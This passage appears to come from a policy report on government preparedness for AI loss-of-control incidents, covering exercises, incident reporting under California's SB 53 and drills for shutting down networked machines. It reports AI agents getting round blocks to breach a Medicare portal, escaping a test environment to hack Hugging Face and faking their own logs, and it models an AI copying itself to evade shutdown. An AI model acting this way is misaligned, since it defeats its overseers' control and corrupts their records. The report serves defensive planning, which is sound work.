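The time each method takes may not settle the choice either. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects that had probably contributed to at least four major incidents. If they worked half-time, they spent about 800 hours. RAND's 50 Robot Insurgency players spent about 100 hours in total, but that excludes the time RAND's staff needed to design the exercise and analyse the results.

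The two methods could also work together. Mylius proposes that AI companies share their loss scenarios with governments, which could use them to write response plans and run tabletop exercises. The delayed shutdown would suit a tabletop because it depends on a decision. A facilitator could have one player represent the security team and another the research project, then see whether anyone has the authority to stop the agent.

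Deriving scenarios from STPA is only a proposal for now. Each event in these scenarios would have a traceable cause, which might answer some of the criticism that designers choose whatever is most frightening. The scenarios would also reveal a company's weaknesses, so companies may be reluctant to share them.

### The Medicare portal breach

Services Australia, which runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, publishes spending figures through an online portal. In June 2026, researchers at OpenAI used an internal model to look into public spending on medicines, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). The model got round repeated blocks, reached files that the agency had not made public and wrote files to the agency's server. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, investigators had found no evidence that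 the model had seen anyone's personal information.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages released to parliament. The agent broke in early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days later. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, after another 29 days, and the news took nine more to reach the prime minister's office:

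54 + 29 + 9 = 92 days

OpenAI found the breach only when it looked back over billions of training and evaluation runs. Services Australia seems not to have noticed anything until the email arrived. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, who thinks other organisations without dedicated monitoring should assume that they can't see what their agents are doing either. A security company may have an interest in recommending monitoring, but the dates support Sharma's view that detection was far too slow.

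OpenAI sent its email to an address where members of the public report security problems, and called the matter a "security vulnerability". Staff first looked at it about 36 hours later and checked whether the vulnerability was real, as they presumably would with any tip. They confirmed it on 15 September and told the Australian Cyber Security Centre. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which might have recognised the importance of the message sooner, heard only on the ninth day.

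Albanese called both the delay and the method of notification unacceptable. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

An analyst could have predicted these failures by applying STPA's questions to a developer's notice to a government. The developer might never send it, send it late or to the wrong place, or stop answering questions too soon. OpenAI's notice was late and went to the wrong place. This is easy to see in hindsight, but almost a year before the breach, Somani and colleagues had recommended that governments consider compulsory reporting.

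The breach still provided real figures for how long detection and notification took, which analysis could not. It also put pressure on the government to act. Albanese set up a taskforce led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* covers the breach itself, escalation, information sharing between agencies and the country's wider crisis arrangements.

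However, the breach was not a loss of control in Gruetzemacher's sense, because regaining control was neither extremely costly nor impossible. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had kept its access, and could presumably have stopped the agent if anyone had been watching.

The breach is also hard to place on the scale proposed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. The agent was running inside OpenAI's training and evaluation work, which suggests level 1, but it broke into a real government server, which suggests at least level 2. Officials who wanted to use the scale in an emergency would have to settle such questions beforehand.

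### Comparing exercises, analysis and the breach

The table compares RAND's Robot Insurgency and European exercises with the three written analyses and the Medicare breach.

| Need | Exercises | Written analyses | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Partly: European officials wanted their own way to judge AI risks | Yes: no agreed warning signs exist, and one analysis proposes seven | Yes: OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach |
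| Attribution | Yes, in all four American runs | Barely: responders must tell an accident from a hostile system | Not tested, because OpenAI identified its own agent |
| Escalation thresholds | Yes, in Europe | Yes: none are agreed, and two analyses propose scales | Yes: the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office |
| Shutdown | Yes, in all four American runs | Yes, in more technical detail | Not tested |
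| Secure communications | Yes, in one American run | Only in passing | Not tested, though the notice went to a public mailbox |
| Recovery | Yes: backup systems | Yes, including a check that the AI system is gone | Barely tested, with one portal to repair |
| International contact | Yes: a back channel to China, and arrangements that can start quickly | Yes, but without a plan | Yes: an American company was slow to warn a foreign government |

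Secure communications comes closest to being a need that only players found. But Gruetzemacher mentions in a footnote that officials might be unable to reach the people who control infrastructure, and suggests that operators may need standing orders to shut it down. A government would probably want both a channel that would survive, as RAND's players wanted, and standing orders in case it fails.

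Players also noticed conflicts that are easy to miss in a list. RAND's American players noticed that better attribution and closer international contact are linked, with one depending on the other, while an analyst can recommend both without seeing this. Analysts could have worked this out on paper. Gruetzemacher doesn't include it, but that is weak evidence about what analysis can find, because Gruetzemacher deliberately left out geopolitics.

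The exercises missed the check before reconnecting, and they also missed the everyday problem of getting a warning to the right person. European officials wanted information from developers, but nobody seems to have asked which address a developer would write to. A tabletop exercise makes this easy to overlook because players begin with a briefing, so they never have to notice the crisis themselves or find the message in an inbox. An operations-based exercise that began with a real email to Services Australia might have exposed the delay in an afternoon.

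The breach could reveal only the weaknesses it happened to test. It involved one agent, one portal and a company that eventually admitted responsibility. Governments that waited for real incidents to learn how to shut down a hostile system would be learning during the emergency they wanted to prepare for.

The agreement between exercises and analysis is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because some of the same people worked on both. Henri van Soest helped write both the analysis by Somani and colleagues and the report on the European exercises, so someone involved in the exercises was already familiar with the thresholds that officials asked for in 2026. Benjamin Boudreaux co-wrote the Robot Insurgency report and led an earlier RAND paper on planning for loss of control, which Gruetzemacher builds on. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues thank Anton Shenk, apparently the RAND researcher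 who led the report on the Viral Uplift exercises.

Publication dates don't show who had an idea first, either. RAND had begun running Robot Insurgency before it published Somani and colleagues' analysis, so people working on the two could have exchanged ideas at any point. The other two analyses appeared in 2026, when researchers could already read the exercise results.

In a fairer comparison, several groups of players and several groups of analysts who had not seen the earlier reports would work on the same scenario for the same amount of time. Each group would hand in a sealed list of needs, and outside specialists would judge the lists without knowing which method produced them. RAND already has the scenarios and facilitators, so the main extra cost would be recruiting the analysts and judges.

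## How could a capability found in discussion become one that can be tested?

A capability found in discussion can be tested once somebody has defined it, taken responsibility for it and written a procedure that people can attempt. This work seems to have barely begun for the targeted shutdown of networked machines, which all four of RAND's Robot Insurgency groups wanted. The main obstacle is that no organisation clearly has both the responsibility and the legal power to order such a shutdown. Companies and officials could already drill smaller tasks, such as reporting an incident or stopping a company's own model.

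### From a finding to a test

HSEEP already connects one exercise to the next. Under the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)*, leaders take past exercise results into account when they set priorities, and those priorities guide later exercises. This works well for a shortfall, because the capability already has an owner and a target. For a missing capability, planners have to create both. What each exercise type requires suggests this order:

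1. Name the means: describe what responders must be able to do, without choosing a product.
2. Find an owner who is responsible for the task, and a legal authority to carry it out.
3. Set a measurable target, with a quantity and a time limit.
4. Write the procedure in a workshop with the people who would have to follow it.
5. Drill one function in one organisation until its staff meet the target.
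6. Join several functions in a functional exercise, in real time.

The invented chlorine town could get through the first three steps in a few weeks. The county health officer takes charge of testing houses after a leak and sets a target of clearing 900 homes in three days, or 300 a day. The vague worry raised at the tabletop is now an ordinary shortfall in capacity, because the state's contractor can test only 30 homes a day and the county needs ten times that.

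Planners will sometimes have to go back a step. People drafting the procedure may discover, for example, that the target is unrealistic or that the owner lacks the power to enter private homes.

### A worked example: shutting down networked machines

Suppose a state wants to be able to shut down machines that a rogue AI system has infected or might infect. The state and all the numbers in this example are illustrative.

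"Shutdown" could mean cutting a site's network connection, stopping its machines, turning off its power or asking a developer to stop an AI model. These actions have very different effects. A warehouse robot may keep moving after it loses its connection, and stopping a water pump could do more harm than the attack. The planners therefore define the capability as isolating listed sites from outside networks on request, while staff keep essential services running by hand.

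They also need the list of sites. Smith and colleagues inferred from their players' questions that the government would need to know which systems are in use across the country, and that some machines might need manual backups. The state lists 200 sites, including robot warehouses, depots for driverless cars and water plants. Its emergency office will issue the order, and each operator will isolate its own site.

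The planners set two targets. The emergency office must notify every operator within 60 minutes of the decision, and operators must isolate 90% of the listed sites (180) within four hours.

Workshop participants then settle who can give the order, which sites are exempt and who decides when to reconnect. Operators also need a way to check that an order is genuine, since an AI system that has compromised the telephone network might forge one.

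The emergency office drills the notice first. Five duty officers telephone the operators, and each call takes four minutes, including the identity check:

200 calls × 4 minutes ÷ 5 officers = 160 minutes

The office misses its target by 100 minutes. To finish within an hour, it would need either 14 officers or an automatic message that operators confirm. It chooses the automatic message and passes the next drill.

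In the functional exercise, operators work through the procedure while controllers simulate the machines. After four hours they have isolated 150 sites, 30 short of the target. Most of the late operators received the order on time but waited for their lawyers to approve it. The drill could not have shown this delay, because it ended when the message arrived.

Even a state that met both targets might not have contained the AI system. Twenty sites would still be connected. If each had an independent 5% chance of holding a working copy, the chance of at least one surviving copy would be:

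1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The target measures how well operators carry out an order, and planners would need other evidence to judge whether the order would end the emergency. Counting sites also treats a depot with ten vehicles the same as one with a thousand, so planners may want to give some sites more weight.

### Where the steps stall today

The table compares the example with the current situation in the United States. Its entries are judgments based on the exercises, laws and incidents covered here, because nobody seems to have published a full assessment.

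| Step | What exists | What seems to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Name the means | A general request from RAND's players | An agreed meaning of "shutdown" and a list of sites |
| Find an owner and authority | Operators' control over their own machines; general emergency powers | One body responsible for the order, with a clear legal basis |
| Set a target | A standard format for targets | Evidence of how fast an AI system might spread |
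| Write the procedure | Agencies and companies that already plan together for cyber incidents | A procedure that covers robots, vehicles and utilities |
| Drill one function | Companies that can stop their own systems | A common standard to measure them against |
| Join the functions | Emergency operations centres | Most of the items above |

The second step is the hardest because it requires a political decision. California came close to making part of that decision in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required leading AI companies to maintain a kill switch. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, SB 53, the narrower law Newsom signed a year later, left out the kill switch, and the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law.

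SB 1047 would have solved only part of the problem. A developer's kill switch would presumably stop the developer's own models, but not a stolen copy running elsewhere or a warehouse robot that the model had reprogrammed. Governors and presidents have general emergency powers that might cover some of these cases. Lawyers would have to work out which sites those powers apply to and who would pay for the losses.

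Operators could agree to a shutdown voluntarily, much as neighbouring towns sign mutual aid agreements. This would be quicker than passing a law, and an agreement with even ten operators would be enough for a workshop and a drill. But the companies that would lose most from a false alarm would probably be the least willing to sign.

### Giving players the capability before anyone builds it

A government might want to know whether a capability is worth having before paying for it. Smith and colleagues propose running Robot Insurgency again and giving players something earlier groups lacked, such as the ability to analyse and attribute the attack quickly. Another version could assume that the country had already invested in protecting its infrastructure. The aim is to learn which capabilities would help most. Players could also critique draft playbooks, which would help with the fourth step.

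RAND has not explained how it would compare the results, but one approach would be to have outside judges score each group's final advice to the president. Suppose the average scores came out like this:

| What players are given | Illustrative score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Neither capability | 3 |
| Fast attribution | 5 |
| Targeted shutdown | 4 |
| Both | 9 |

Here shutdown adds one point by itself but four when players also have attribution, presumably because they then know what to shut down. A government that could afford only one of these capabilities would start with attribution. If it tested each capability separately, a government might wrongly conclude that shutdown was hardly worth buying.

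With five groups for each version, the comparison would take 20 runs. This is feasible, since RAND ran 52 in about a year. But groups differ a lot, so a one-point gap between versions could easily be due to chance.

Reruns could also help planners choose a target. One group might receive a shutdown that reaches 50% of sites, another 70% and another 90%. If players relied on the shutdown only when it reached 90%, the state in the example would have some reason for its target.

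However, a rerun cannot show that anyone could build the capability. It works in the exercise because the facilitator says it does, which is a deliberate version of the "hand wave" that wargamers warn about. The designers would also have to decide how far a shutdown slows the rogue agents, and that assumption could determine how the capabilities rank. A capability that scores slightly lower may still be the better purchase if it costs a tenth as much.

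RAND does not seem to have published results from reruns of this kind. Until it does, the closest thing to a ranking of capabilities is the number of groups that asked for each one. It is a weak ranking because players can ask for as much as they like without giving anything up.

### From a federal tabletop to a playbook

The US government has already taken one AI topic from discussion to a written document. On 13 June 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the first federal tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024), a notice for water companies, describes it as a four-hour exercise with more than 50 AI experts from government and industry.

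The scenario was a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. Participants worked through how they would share information and coordinate their response, and looked for weaknesses in their existing plans. CISA later held a second exercise. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the lessons from both would go into an AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook. CISA had hoped to publish the playbook by the end of 2024, but it came out in 2025.

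That is fast for government, largely because the second step was easy. CISA already ran the partnership with these companies and needed no new legal power to ask them to share information. A shutdown procedure would have neither advantage.

CISA had planned the playbook before the first exercise, and the scenario document listed "desired discussion outcomes" alongside the questions for participants, so the playbook is not an example of a discovery either. Planning this way is sensible for a meeting that has to produce a document, but it is a poor way to find needs that the organisers haven't thought of.

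A playbook also completes only the fourth step. To test it, CISA could give a company's night staff a simulated incident and measure how long useful facts take to reach the right federal official. A good result would still be weak evidence about loss of control, because the exercises were about sharing information rather than stopping a system that nobody controls.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, mainly classifies types of loss of control and recommends ways to prevent them. It calls for "easy-to-enact emergency response plans" but leaves others to write them, so it does not fill this gap.

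Apollo's classification of loss of control could help planners decide what to test. Apollo calls an event "bounded" if it does great damage but people can contain it, though doing so may take great resources. Planners can set a time limit for containing a bounded event, but no exercise can test recovery from "strict" loss of control, which means human extinction.

### Incident notices under SB 53

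California's SB 53 provides most of what a drill needs. Since January 2026, it has required large AI developers to publish how they respond to critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks (CalMatters, 2025). Each of these companies should therefore already have a written procedure.

The law also gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The report to Cal OES must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Developers can file the report through a portal on Cal OES's *Transparency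 in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

In a drill, an evaluator could hand a company's weekend staff simulated evidence that its model is interfering with equipment at a chemical plant. The evaluator would record when someone recognised the danger, who decided that the 24-hour limit applied and whom they contacted. A second evaluator at the receiving agency would check whether anyone read the message.

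The choice of recipient may well cause trouble, because the 24-hour notice can go to any suitable law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. One employee might call the FBI and another the county sheriff. The notice could also go unread for more than 24 hours, as OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach did.

Staff may also disagree about when the 15-day limit starts. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill counts from the incident, but the law counts from its discovery. OpenAI sent its email about the Medicare breach 29 days after recording the breach, which would have been 14 days late under the law's limit. The weeks before OpenAI found the breach would not have counted.

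A drill that begins when an evaluator hands over the evidence has the same weakness. Companies could also hide a simulated incident in their ordinary monitoring data and time how long staff take to find it.

#### When the correct answer is to report nothing

A company could pass such a drill without the government learning anything. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

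*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the threshold is so high. Three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm, at least a bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Companies may be unable to judge that risk until they have investigated, even though reports are required to get that kind of information.

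Evaluators could therefore give staff ten short cases, including one like the Hugging Face case, and ask which the law covers and which the government would want to know about. If the two lists differ widely, changing the law matters more than training the staff. OpenAI seems to accept that the law is too weak, although Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company had previously opposed SB 53.

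SB 53 also requires little detail in a notice. Arnold and Llerena list questions that an official would want answered, including whether any harm is continuing and how hard it was to stop. SB 53 does not specifically require either answer, so a notice could comply with the law and still be little use to someone deciding whether to shut down a data centre. Developers and Cal OES could agree on a longer emergency form at a workshop without waiting for the legislature.

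A report to Cal OES also does not automatically reach anyone who can act on it. The office may pass reports to the federal government but does not have to. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats how to sort incident information as a choice California still has to make. Once Cal OES has settled its procedure, a functional exercise could follow a simulated report from the developer to the state and then to a federal agency.

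### Stopping a model inside one company

A single company can also practise a shutdown, because it owns the computers and needs nobody's permission to turn them off. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). This planned pause shows that a company can stop some of its own work, although an emergency stop would be much harder.

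Hugging Face detected the breach and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, KQED reported. It did not need to know who was responsible to do so. RAND's players spent much of their time on attribution, but a company under attack can often isolate its own systems before it knows who is responsible.

In a drill, a developer could order its staff to stop every running copy of one model within a time limit. Beforehand, an evaluator would start 20 harmless, marked copies in places where employees normally run the model. If staff stopped 17 in time, they would have found 85%, and the three they missed would show where the company's records were incomplete.

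The evaluator should check the machines directly, because staff who relied only on logs might report a complete shutdown while some copies were still running. The agents in the OpenAI incident faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the investigators' findings in Mission Local, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

### Tests that could cause harm

A full-scale exercise that really isolated 200 sites could interrupt water supplies, strand vehicles and damage equipment that doesn't restart properly. RAND's players wanted shutdown plans that avoided catastrophic effects on the public, and a test that caused such effects would be very hard to justify. This seems to rule out a full-scale exercise across many sites of live critical infrastructure.

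It is much weaker against smaller tests. The chlorine town used a smoke machine instead of chlorine. Operators could similarly isolate spare equipment, or one site during planned maintenance. The state could choose 20 of its 200 sites at random and test them one at a time. If 18 met the time limit, the best estimate for all 200 would be 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 70% to 99%. Random selection matters because the operators who volunteer are likely to be the best prepared.

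Separate tests would also miss problems that arise only when everyone acts together, such as 50 operators needing the same repair company. Controllers can simulate some of these problems in a functional exercise, but only the ones they think of.

A shutdown system creates a new danger because anyone who could forge the order could close 200 sites, even with no AI system involved. Planners can test for this safely by sending a false order during a functional exercise and counting how many operators obey it. If many do, the state may be safer without the system until it fixes the identity check.

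### An opponent that adapts

Unlike a chlorine cloud, an AI system might read the response plan and adapt to it, or notice the first sites going offline and copy itself elsewhere. The four-hour target could be adequate or useless, depending on how fast the system spreads. If it began at one site and doubled its sites every hour, it would occupy 16 after four hours. If it doubled them every 20 minutes, it could occupy all 200 in just over two and a half hours.

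Real agents have done things that their developer did not expect. Arnold and Llerena describe how the models in the Hugging Face incident, which were supposed to have no internet access, found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to get out. A team that had rehearsed only the expected sequence of events might have been slower to believe what was happening.

The objection is a good reason not to treat a passed exercise as proof of safety. Rehearsing is still useful, though, because some parts of a response hardly depend on what the AI system does. Whether the agent spreads in minutes or days, operators need to know who can give an order, how to check it and how to run a water plant by hand. Staff who can already do these things will have more time for whatever the planners failed to predict.

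For the parts that depend on the opponent, organisers can change the scenario each time and have a separate team play the AI system. That team would be free to move when players isolate a site. Evaluators would look at how quickly staff notice that the plan has stopped working and what they do next. However, humans may play an AI system badly because they think more slowly and can't copy themselves.

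Organisers could use a real AI agent as the opponent on a closed network of simulated machines. This would be more realistic, but the Hugging Face breach also began in a test environment that was supposed to be closed. Until developers can reliably contain their own tests, organisers would be wise to use human opponents, or at least a weaker model on computers with no physical connection to anything else.
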